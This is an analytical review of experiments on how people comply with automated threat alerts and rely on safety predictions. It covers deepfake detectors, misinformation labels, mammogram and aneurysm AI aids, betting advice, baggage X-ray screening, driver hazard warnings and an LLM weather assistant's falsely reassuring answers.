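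A PPV is also an average over all of a system's alarms, some of which are much more likely to be true than others. An AI can instead give a probability for each case. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, which had 201 people identify plants and animals in photographs. Participants who saw a probability beside each of the AI's suggestions were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranked suggestions. Always choosing the AI's top suggestion would have been right 59% of the time. None of the answers stood for danger or safety, so the experiment didn't test whether case-by-case probabilities change compliance and reliance by different amounts.

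## What people infer from a false-positive rate

A user who knows only a detector's false-positive rate has to guess how many threats it misses. A high rate may come from a poor detector that also misses many threats, or from a sensitive detector that raises an alarm on weak evidence and misses hardly any.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, studied how people use a deepfake detector's false-positive rate when they know nothing else about its accuracy. Deepfakes are images, audio or video fabricated or altered with AI for malicious purposes. The researchers chose the false-positive rate because they expected users to notice false alarms most, for example when a detector flags a user's own photographs as synthetic.

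### The deepfake experiment

In an online experiment, 390 people in the United States judged whether photographs of faces were real or synthetic. Beside each face they saw an AI's prediction, either "synthetic" (the threat prediction) or "real" (the safe one). Each person judged 32 faces with each of two AIs, in random order. According to the instructions, one AI had a false-positive rate of 3% and the other had a rate of 30%.

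The experimenters invented both AIs and chose their predictions, giving each the same record. Half of the 32 faces were synthetic. Each AI labeled 16 faces "synthetic" and 16 "real", and 8 labels of each kind were wrong.

About half of the participants first read two cases of harm described in a US government report. In one, a gang fakes images of a tourist in captivity and demands a ransom from the family. In the other, a mother allegedly made deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates drinking, vaping and posing nude. The rest went straight to the task.

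| | AI with a 3% false-positive rate | AI with a 30% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, no harm cases | 59% | 53% |
| Reliance, no harm cases | 67% | 74% |
| Compliance, after harm cases | 57% | 63% |
| Reliance, after harm cases | 70% | 72% |

Compliance and reliance here are simple rates of agreement with each label. All the differences between the two AIs are statistically significant except the one in reliance after the harm cases. The differences are small, since 6 or 7 percentage points is about one face out of 16.

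Neither group fit the independence hypothesis, which predicts that false alarms lower compliance but don't affect reliance. Without the harm cases, a higher false-positive rate lowered compliance but also raised reliance. In the joystick-and-gauge and digit-search experiments, more false alarms seemed to reduce reliance. But people in those experiments experienced the false alarms, while Zhou's participants only read about them.

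Zhou and colleagues also tested the model from *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, by Chancey, Bliss, Yamani and Handley, in which errors affect behaviour partly through trust. Trust averaged 3.75 out of 7 for the AI with the 3% rate and 3.62 for the other, and it did not mediate the effect of the false-positive rate on compliance or reliance.

This is weak evidence that trust was irrelevant. The three trust questions were about following other people's opinions, such as whether participants must trust the AI if most other users did. The mediation analysis also combined two groups whose compliance moved in opposite directions, so average compliance was about 58% with either AI and there was no overall effect for trust to explain. There was an overall effect on reliance, of about 5 points, but the trust scores were almost unrelated to it.

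### Guessing how many fakes the AI misses

Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants took a high false-positive rate as a sign that the AI would rarely mistake a synthetic image for a real one. Whether that inference is sound depends on what stays the same when the false-positive rate rises. The table compares two assumptions about this, with half of the images synthetic.

| What the two AIs share | False-positive rate | Hit rate | PPV | NPV |
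|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of 90% | 3% | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| Hit rate of 90% | 30% | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Sensitivity (d′) of 2 | 3% | 55% | 95% | 68% |
| Sensitivity (d′) of 2 | 30% | 93% | 76% | 91% |

If two AIs each detect 90% of fakes, the one with more false alarms is less likely to be right both when it labels an image fake and when it labels one real. It correctly labels fewer real images as real, so the fakes it misses make up a larger share of the images it labels real. A rational user would comply with it less and rely on it slightly less.

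If the AIs are equally sensitive and differ only in their thresholds, the false-positive rate determines the hit rate. A false-positive rate of 3% has a z of −1.88. Adding the d′ of 2 gives 0.12, which corresponds to a hit rate of 55%. A false-positive rate of 30% has a z of −0.52, which becomes 1.48, or a hit rate of 93%. The AI with more false alarms therefore misses far fewer fakes, and its NPV is 91%, compared with 68% for the other AI. For any d′ above zero, the AI with more false alarms misses fewer fakes and has the higher NPV.

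People need not assume that the two AIs are equally sensitive. When the false-positive rate rises from 3% to 30%, the share of real images that the AI labels "real" falls from 97% to 70%, so the NPV rises if the miss rate falls by more than 28%. If the AI with the 3% rate misses 10% of fakes, the other AI's "real" labels are more likely to be correct as long as it misses fewer than about 7%.

Consistent with this inference, participants who had not read the harm cases complied less with the AI that had the higher false-positive rate and relied on it more. However, the labels they saw did not support the inference. With a d′ of 2, the AI with the 3% rate should have labeled about 9 of the 32 faces synthetic, and the AI with the 30% rate about 20, but both labeled 16 synthetic.

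Someone who noticed this and assumed that half of the faces were fake should have concluded the opposite. At a false-positive rate of 30%, about 5 of the 16 "synthetic" labels would be false alarms. The other 11 would be correct, so the AI would have missed about 5 of the 16 fakes, or 30%. By the same reasoning, the AI with the 3% rate would have missed only 3%. Participants probably did not count the labels, and they may not have had a firm idea of how many faces were fake. If they did infer a looser threshold, they inferred it from the stated rate, not from anything the AI did.

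The instructions make it harder still to know what participants believed. They correctly defined a false positive as a real image that the AI calls synthetic. But they illustrated the 30% rate by saying that of 100 photos the AI identified as fake, "ONLY 30" were real. That describes a PPV of 70%, not a false-positive rate of 30%. The text for the other AI contained the same error, with 3 photos out of 100, which describes a PPV of 97%. Both texts added that the AI rarely misclassified real images as fake, which is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 30%.

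Participants who relied on the example could still have made the inference about misses. With half of the images fake and a d′ of 2, PPVs of 97% and 70% imply NPVs of 62% and 94%. The faulty wording therefore does not rule out this explanation, but it means the experiment tested a mixture of two kinds of information.

### Answering "real" more often

A simpler explanation may be that participants called more faces real when the AI had the higher false-positive rate, whichever label it gave. Among those who had not read the harm cases, "real" answers rose by almost the same amount after both labels, from 41% to 47% after "synthetic" and from 67% to 74% after "real". A warning that an AI often labels genuine photographs synthetic might make people more reluctant to call any face fake.

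If that is all that happened, the labels should have influenced people about equally with either AI. The index from earlier, compliance + reliance − 1, measures this influence. It works unusually well here because the labels were right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored them would score about zero regardless of their own skill at spotting fakes.

| | AI with a 3% rate | AI with a 30% rate |
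|---|---|---|
| Index, no harm cases | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Index, after harm cases | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| All faces called synthetic, no harm cases | 46% | 39.5% |
| All faces called synthetic, after harm cases | 43.5% | 45.5% |

These figures are calculated from the average compliance and reliance that Zhou and colleagues report, and are not results of their analysis. The averages have standard errors of 1 or 2 percentage points, so a change of a few hundredths in the index could easily have gone unnoticed.

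Without the harm cases, the index hardly changed. A general shift towards answering "real" would predict this, and an inference that the AI with more false alarms missed fewer fakes would predict nearly the same result. If people agreed with each label exactly as often as they believed it was right, assuming equal sensitivity would give an index of 0.63 for the AI with the 3% rate and 0.67 for the other, because moving a threshold improves one predictive value and worsens the other. Assuming equal hit rates would make the index fall from 0.87 to 0.63. The steady index is therefore evidence against the idea that participants thought the AI with more false alarms was worse all round. It does not show whether they thought that AI missed fewer fakes or whether they just became more inclined to answer "real".

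An unaided baseline would help, but participants never judged faces without a label. The missing baseline also makes another result harder to interpret. In all four conditions, participants agreed with "real" labels more than with "synthetic" ones, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that people found the "real" labels more convincing. But the faces came from a dataset by Nightingale and Farid, who had found that people could not tell such synthetic faces from real ones. If participants tended to answer "real" when unsure, whatever the label, that habit could produce much of the gap.

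### The implied truth effect

Zhou and colleagues relate the high reliance to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false content make the rest seem more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) by showing 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. Some participants saw no warnings. For the others, six of the false headlines carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed them.

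The notices slightly lowered how accurate people thought false headlines were. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines with a notice got an average rating of 0.187, compared with 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. But people who saw the notices rated false headlines without one slightly higher than that group did (0.229 against 0.220), and they also rated true headlines slightly higher (0.542 against 0.530). This side effect was about a third as large as the effect of the notices.

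The absence of a warning on a headline is an implicit prediction of safety, and believing the headline more because of it is a kind of reliance. This is rational, because half of all the headlines in the experiment were true, compared with 12 of the 18 (67%) without a warning. But the six false headlines without a warning gained credibility along with the true ones.

In a second experiment, 1,568 social media users said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. They would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines when there were no stamps. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true headlines, and would consider sharing only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines.

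This is because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true when there were only "FALSE" stamps, but only 4 of 8 were when there were both stamps, so the lack of a stamp no longer suggested that a headline was true. People's answers to a follow-up question fit this account. When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% when there were both stamps.

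Later experiments mostly tested labels marking images or text as AI-generated rather than false. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, used Instagram-style posts in Germany. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations and made unlabeled images seem slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth as large. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, also found that labeling only some AI-generated content made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

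Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Some claims were true and some false, and each came with a human-made or an AI-generated image. When the AI-generated images were labeled, people believed more of the false claims shown with unlabeled human-made images and fewer of the true claims shown with labeled images. The labels did not detectably change people's overall tendency to answer "true" or "false".

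*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines in two experiments with 4,976 participants. That result is compatible with a small effect. In the second experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered ratings by only 0.11 points on a six-point scale. An implied effect a third of that size would be about 0.04 points, which is within the margin of error (−0.04 to 0.11). Together, the experiments suggest that the effect is real but small.

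The implied truth effect does not explain why Zhou's participants relied more on the AI with the higher false-positive rate. Every face had a label, whereas the headline experiment left some headlines unstamped, so participants had no missing labels to interpret. Explicitly labeling something as genuine can also raise belief in it. People would consider sharing 46.0% of the headlines stamped "TRUE", compared with 40.9% of true headlines when there were no stamps. That might account for some of the high reliance on both AIs, but both called 16 faces real, so a difference between them needs another explanation. Bayes' rule does not provide one, because if the hit rate stays the same, an AI that gives more false alarms provides weaker evidence when it calls a face real. The implied truth effect would predict more reliance on this AI only if people also guessed that it misses fewer fakes.

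### Why the harm cases reversed the effect on compliance

Participants who had read about harm complied more with the AI that had the higher false-positive rate (63%, compared with 57% for the other AI), which none of these explanations predicts. Its "synthetic" labels were less likely to be correct under any of the assumptions above. Fear of missing a fake could justify complying more with both AIs, but it doesn't justify favoring the one whose alarms were less accurate.

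The AI's labels had more influence on these participants when its false-positive rate was higher. They called a few more faces synthetic after a "synthetic" label and slightly fewer after a "real" one, so they weren't just calling more faces synthetic regardless of the label. Their index rose from 0.27 to 0.35. In Zhou and colleagues' own analysis, the effect of the false-positive rate on overall agreement with the AI depended significantly on whether people had read the cases, which supports a difference between the groups.

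Zhou and colleagues propose that people who see deepfakes as a serious risk side with an AI that errs toward caution. Bartlett and McCarley's baggage-screening experiment provided no support for the similar idea that people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. Zhou and colleagues' explanation also requires that the harm cases made participants more worried, and there is no sign that they did. On a questionnaire at the end, perceived risk averaged 4.78 out of 7 among those who had read the cases and 4.90 among those who had not, a difference easily explained by chance. The cases might have caused worry that faded over the 64 faces, but the experiment cannot show this.

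The choice of cases may partly explain the reversal. The text about the cheerleaders also said that the deepfake accusation had collapsed and that several forensic experts thought the videos were authentic. A reader might come away afraid of being fooled by a deepfake or afraid of accusing someone wrongly, and these fears would push compliance in opposite directions. The reversal is too large to dismiss as chance, but its cause will be hard to determine until someone repeats the study with clearer materials.

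### Conditions that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a group that knows the hit rate. Suppose participants learn that half of the faces are fake, that both AIs detect 90% of fakes, and that one AI wrongly flags 3% of real faces and the other 30%. They would then know that both AIs miss the same share of fakes, and the NPV is slightly lower for the AI with more false alarms (88% against 91%). If people relied more on that AI because they thought it missed fewer fakes, the increase in reliance should disappear or turn into a small decrease. If a higher false-alarm rate makes people answer "real" more often regardless, the increase should remain.

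Experimenters could supply the missing baseline by mixing in some faces marked as not examined by the AI. If a higher false-positive rate shifts participants towards answering "real" in general, they should call more of these unexamined faces real when working with the AI that has the higher rate. If participants are instead making an inference about misses, only their judgements of labelled faces should change. The unexamined faces would also show whether a "real" label adds any credibility. If it does, participants should call faces with that label real more often than unexamined faces.

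A more direct and very easy check would be to ask participants, after they read each description, how many of 100 fakes they think the AI would miss. If they expect fewer misses from the AI with the 30% false-positive rate, and those who expect the biggest difference also show the biggest increase in reliance, that would be good evidence that they treat a high false-positive rate as a sign of a loose threshold.

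## Evidence from medicine, security screening, driving and betting

Most of the experiments so far used simplified tasks, such as finding a digit or reading a gauge. In studies closer to real work, people also follow one kind of prediction more than the other. But many of these studies combine compliance and reliance in one score, and others have no unaided baseline.

### Messages about mammograms

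*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments in which 152 students searched mammograms for cancer. Each student judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a digitally added cancer. A simulated AI gave a threat prediction for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 cancer-free images. Students knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, but not how often, and they received no feedback. The experiments differed only in the wording of the messages and in whether a safe prediction came with a message.

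| Experiment | Threat prediction | Safe prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | No message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The AI was right in 18% of its threat predictions (its PPV) and 95% of its safe predictions (its NPV), but the two predictions were equally strong evidence. Before any prediction, the odds of a cancer were 1 to 9. A threat prediction doubled them to 1 to 4.5, and a safe prediction halved them to 1 to 18.

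Overall, students missed more cancers after safe predictions than after threat predictions, and gave more false alarms after threat predictions. Patterson and Kunar call this over-reliance, but each result mixes compliance and reliance. Students may have missed more cancers after safe predictions because those predictions reassured them, or because the threat predictions helped them find cancers they would have overlooked. Separating the two requires an unaided baseline, which Patterson and Kunar recommend for future work. They also cite earlier experiments with such a baseline, in which people missed cancers more often when an AI had failed to mark them than when no AI was used, so reliance probably explains some of the extra misses.

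Comparing the experiments gives better evidence about reliance, because experiments 1 and 3 differed only in whether a safe prediction appeared as "Cancer Absent" or as no message, as did experiments 2 and 4. Students missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap between misses after safe and threat predictions was wider. An explicit "Cancer Absent" therefore seems to encourage more reliance than silence does. False alarms did not detectably differ, which suggests that the explicit message made students stop searching sooner. If they had searched just as thoroughly but demanded stronger evidence before reporting a cancer, they should also have given fewer false alarms.

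In experiment 2, students missed more cancers when the AI displayed "Cancer Likely" than when it displayed nothing, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Patterson and Kunar found no convincing explanation. The reversal contributes to the difference between silence and explicit messages, but the advantage of silence does not depend entirely on experiment 2, because students in experiment 1 missed fewer cancers overall than those in the other experiments.

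### Marks in the wrong place

Mammogram software often draws a box around a suspicious area. The box is a threat prediction for that area, but it can also suggest that the rest of the image is safe. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports two experiments on the effect of misplaced boxes, each with 20 people who were not trained to read mammograms. In each condition, they judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The simulated AI boxed the cancer in 60 of these, boxed a different area in 20, and drew no box in the other 20. It also drew a box on 225 of the 900 cancer-free images.

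People missed the fewest cancers when a box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place and the most when there was no box. They also gave more false alarms when cancer-free images had a box. How many cancers they missed overall depended on when they saw the boxes.

| When people saw the AI's boxes | Experiment | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the image | 1 | 26% |
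| After a first answer, if they asked | 1 | 32% |
| Together with the image | 2 | 29% |
| After a first answer, every time | 2 | 21% |

People who could choose whether to consult the AI did so for 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the AI's boxes appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%). In the second experiment, people always had to confirm or change their first answer after seeing the AI's result. This reduced misses without a detectable change in false alarms.

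The largest difference in miss rates, 32% versus 21%, is between two separate experiments. Kunar had also encouraged people in the second experiment to take their time, because many in the first had answered in less than a fifth of a second. But when the boxes appeared automatically, the second group missed slightly more cancers than the first, so it was not simply a more careful group. The fairer comparison is within the second experiment, where asking for confirmation reduced misses from 29% to 21%.

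The improvement came from images with a misplaced box. When the box was correct, people missed more cancers if they gave a first answer before seeing it (11%, compared with 6% without a first answer). When there was no box, the procedure made no detectable difference, even though people had to search the image before they knew whether a box would appear. Asking for a first answer did not clearly make people rely less on the absence of a box. They may have searched less carefully the first time because they expected the AI to catch whatever they missed. Kunar discusses this possibility in connection with an earlier eye-movement study.

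The figures for misplaced boxes may also exaggerate the improvement. People reported only whether an image contained a cancer, so anyone who mistook the area inside a misplaced box for a cancer scored a hit. Kunar acknowledges this and recommends asking people to point to the cancer. Second answers took about half a second on average, less than half as long as first answers, so people probably did not search the image again. Kunar thinks they trusted the AI to have found something they had overlooked. But people who trusted the boxes more should also have given more false alarms on cancer-free images with a box, and they did not. Perhaps many had already found the cancer themselves and kept their answer when a box appeared elsewhere.

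### Nurses, radiologists and the direction of the error

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some saw an AI's estimate, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. A high percentage acts as a prediction of threat and a low one as a prediction of safety, although the system has no cutoff between them.

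Participants distinguished emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A loss of 100% would mean that they no longer distinguished the two groups at all, and a larger loss would mean that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

The score combines two kinds of error caused by misleading predictions. Reliance made people less concerned about an emergency patient after seeing a low percentage, and compliance made them more concerned about a stable patient after seeing a high one. Either could account for most of the 96% to 120%. Reporting the change in concern separately for emergencies and non-emergencies would show how much each contributed.

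The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from a simulated AI. When a suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures also do not separate wrong suggestions that were too high from those that were too low.

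*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports the effect of false positives separately. Nine readers examined scans of brain arteries from 20 cases, with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

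| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

This is good evidence of compliance because the same readers also judged the scans without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the effect on inexperienced readers is large. Very experienced readers showed no overall change, unlike the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study, whose accuracy fell sharply.

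The form of the advice may explain part of this difference. A mark on an artery directs the reader to one place, where an expert may recognise a harmless variation in anatomy. A suggested rating for a whole mammogram gives the expert nothing so specific to check. When the AI marks nothing, the expert has even less to go on, because finding a missed aneurysm means searching the whole scan. Experience might therefore protect people better from complying with false alarms than from relying on misses.

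Experts can overrule a false reassurance. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), there were 86 occasions on which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI's reading of an X-ray, and they were right on 76. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of these and reported a nonexistent one in 24. The higher count for misses does not show that radiologists resisted them better than false alarms, because the AI may have made more misses. Comparing the two would also require the number of errors of each kind that the radiologists accepted.

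*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), a study of video from a camera that patients swallow, shows the opposite pattern. Readers using the AI recorded only lesions that it had flagged. They may have relied completely on the absence of a flag, or they may have seen few unflagged frames. Either way, it did little harm, because readers missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with the AI, compared with 211 without it.

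Radiologists may also be more willing to overrule an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But second readers dismissed a small number of the AI's correct cancer flags. A general readiness to reject the AI's opinions would explain both results, and would reduce both compliance and reliance. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI as first reader (81%) than with a person (85%).

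### Advice to bet and advice to pass

Elder (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, measured compliance and reliance separately in a task where acting was the risky choice. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Some had a more reliable AI, some a less reliable one, and a control group had none. The condition to be detected is a win, so betting when the AI advises betting is compliance, and passing when it advises passing is reliance.

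People with the more reliable AI relied on it more but did not comply with it more. They were also more accurate and better at distinguishing wins from losses. Elder concludes that the AI was most useful for showing people when not to bet. Participants generally gave the AI's advice too little weight, and only their compliance with the less reliable AI was consistent with probability matching.

This pattern could be rational, because the payoffs encouraged risk-taking. If a winning bet gains 2 points, a losing bet loses 1 and passing changes nothing, betting is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above one in three. The table uses these invented payoffs and assumes that an AI's two kinds of advice are equally accurate.

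| Accuracy of the advice | Chance of a win after "bet" | Best response | Chance of a win after "pass" | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Bet | 40% | Bet |
| 80% | 80% | Bet | 20% | Pass |

A rational bettor would always follow advice to bet from either AI, so more accurate advice could not increase compliance. But the same bettor would follow advice to pass only from the more accurate AI. A change in reliability can therefore affect only one of the two behaviours, even if people trust both kinds of advice equally.

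Elder's result also shows that reliance is not always more fragile than compliance. In the digit-search experiments, students seemed especially reluctant to accept safe predictions, and accepting a wrong one could have made them miss a target. In betting, accepting a wrong "pass" misses a possible gain, while accepting a wrong "bet" loses the stake. If people mainly want to avoid losses, they would be cautious about safe predictions when searching and about advice to act when betting.

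### Subway bags

In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), eighteen graduate students did a task much like the airport example. They searched X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, and 30% of the bags contained one. A simulated AI displayed "Danger" or "Safe" and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The table shows the AI's predictive values, its sensitivity and the students' sensitivity when they used it.

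| AI's accuracy | PPV | NPV | d′ of the AI alone | d′ of students with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 84% | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 63% | 90% | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 79% | 95% | 2.56 | 2.8 |

Because d′ pools answers after both predictions, these results do not show whether students followed "Danger" or "Safe" more. They also do not show that the AI always helped. With these two messages, students outperformed the AI at every level of AI accuracy, but no one measured how well they did alone. Zhou estimates that their unaided d′ was about 2. If so, students with the least accurate AI did slightly worse than they would have without it. Students with the most accurate AI did worse when it added two graded messages, "Warning" and "Possible safe". Their d′ then averaged 1.87, below the AI's 2.56.

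The interviews are more informative about reliance. Students whose AI was right 70% of the time felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully. They also rejected a version of the system that would have forced them to rely on the AI by hiding those images. Their caution was reasonable even though "Safe" was correct much more often than "Danger", because about one in six "Safe" bags contained a forbidden item. Students with the most accurate AI were willing to let the system hide the images. Each group had only six students, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

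### Road hazards

Drivers often have to respond before they can study the evidence closely. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, Song and Wolfe (2026) tested whether imperfect warnings help licensed drivers notice hazards in short dashcam videos. Three beeps signaled a predicted threat, and silence signaled predicted safety.

In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 46 drivers reported whether it was on the left or the right. In one block of trials, the system gave no warning for 20% of the hazards. When it did warn drivers, it beeped between half a second before and a tenth of a second after the hazard began. Beeps at all of these times made drivers respond faster, and the earliest saved about 400 milliseconds. Drivers complied with the beeps in the sense that they used them to prepare a response.

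Participants showed no sign of relying on the system's silence. When it missed a hazard, they responded about as quickly as in a separate block with no warning system. But they knew that every video contained a hazard, so they had no reason to take silence as a sign of safety. The experiment therefore shows that people can use threat predictions without relying on safe ones, but only when they already know a hazard is coming.

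In the second experiment, half of the videos contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers first had to decide whether there was one. For one group, the beeps and the silence were each right 80% of the time. For the other, each was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Drivers in both groups seemed to ignore the system. When there was a hazard, their speed and accuracy did not differ detectably between trials with a correct warning, trials where the system missed the hazard and a separate block with no system. A Bayesian analysis also favoured the conclusion that the warnings had no effect.

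In videos without a hazard, false warning beeps led drivers to answer "no hazard" sooner after the video ended. Their answer contradicted the warning, so they were not complying with it. The beeps may have made them more alert without convincing them that there was a hazard.

Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers tolerate misses and badly timed warnings better than false alarms. This resembles the cry-wolf effect in laboratory alarm studies, but when false alarms were added in the second experiment, hazards also became half as common, and drivers had to decide whether a hazard existed before they located it. To isolate the effect of false alarms, researchers could keep hazards in half of the videos and compare a system that only misses hazards with one that also gives false alarms.

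Ignoring the 80% system may also have been sensible. Drivers located about 93% of hazards correctly and only had to watch the road, so they had little to gain from a less accurate system. A tired or distracted driver might use the same warnings more. Song and Wolfe note that their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms, while some earlier simulator studies in which drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings included eight or fewer.

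### Reassurance without a "safe" label

An AI system can predict safety implicitly, without giving a label or staying silent. For example, if a chatbot describes mild weather and suggests routine precautions, a user may reasonably conclude that no storm is coming, even if the answer never mentions danger.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested an assistant based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 by replaying 69 cases in which the US National Weather Service had an active alert. Without the alert data, 26 of the assistant's 69 answers (38%) were falsely reassuring. These answers described calm conditions or stated that there was no immediate threat, though none explicitly denied that there was an alert. When the assistant had the alert data, none of its answers were falsely reassuring.

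Telling the assistant to disclose that it could not see live alerts did not stop it from giving false reassurance. It disclosed this in 12 of the 69 answers, but 31 others (45%) were falsely reassuring. The rate was 38% without the instruction, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

The assistant also raised false alarms when it lacked alert data, rating the danger as moderate or worse in 15 of 32 cases with no active alert. Adding only the alert data to the prompt reduced this to one case. The missing data therefore made both its threat predictions and its safe predictions less trustworthy.

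These figures measure the assistant's errors. No users took part, so the figures do not show how many people would believe a reassuring answer, stop looking for warnings or stay in a dangerous place. An experiment on reliance could give some people such answers and others no answer, then compare how many in each group check the official alerts. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a paper on medical decision aids, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert, or a low-risk score, as evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of the system's miss rate. The paper presents this as a theory and does not test it.

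Measuring reliance on written answers is difficult because researchers first have to decide which answers predict safety. In Fadurudeen's study, one person, who had also built the assistant, labelled 57 answers as falsely reassuring by hand, and an automated search for reassuring phrases found only 4 of them. Another reader might have classified some answers differently. Users may also disagree about whether a description of clear skies is an all-clear or just a report of current conditions.

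### What could explain the differences

Few of these studies allow separate conclusions about the two behaviours.

| Study | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterson and Kunar: mammogram messages | Probably present, but size unclear | Probably present, and apparently greater with an explicit message |
| Elder: betting | No increase with a more reliable AI | Increased with a more reliable AI |
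| Song and Wolfe: a hazard in every video | Faster responses after warnings | None detected, and no reason to rely |
| Song and Wolfe: hazards in half of the videos | None detected | None detected |

The base rate strongly affects which errors people make because it determines how often they see each kind of wrong prediction. Patterson and Kunar's AI missed a third of cancers and wrongly flagged a third of cancer-free images. The table shows how many errors it would make per 1,000 images if those rates stayed the same.

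| Images with cancer | AI false alarms | AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 | 167 |
| 10% | 300 | 33 |
| 1% | 330 | 3 |

Suppose that an AI has the same error rate on images with and without cancer, and that people accept half of its misses but only a tenth of its false alarms. If half of the images show cancer, people accept 83 misses for every 17 false alarms. With the same number of images, they would accept 17 misses and 30 false alarms if 10% showed cancer, and about 2 misses and 33 false alarms if 1% did. In real screening, where cancer is rare, most of the errors people accept could therefore come from compliance, even if they follow predictions of safety much more readily, though the few accepted misses may still do more harm.

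People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without AI. Kunar describes an earlier search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. A high miss rate after safe predictions may therefore partly reflect how rare the targets are, rather than reliance alone.

The consequences of each error may matter too, as the contrast between betting and searching suggests. The students who searched mammograms harmed nobody when they missed a cancer, so their results may overstate how readily doctors would rely on a prediction of safety.

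People's own ability also affects whether they follow the AI. The drivers, who could already see nearly all of the hazards, ignored the warnings, while inexperienced readers of brain scans often changed their judgement because of a false mark. But very experienced radiologists still gave many wrong ratings after wrong suggestions, and AI Frontiers reports that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The clearest evidence that expertise helps comes from the aneurysm study and concerns compliance with false alarms. To test whether expertise helps equally with reliance, researchers could have the same readers judge scans with planted false marks, scans with planted misses, and the same scans without AI.
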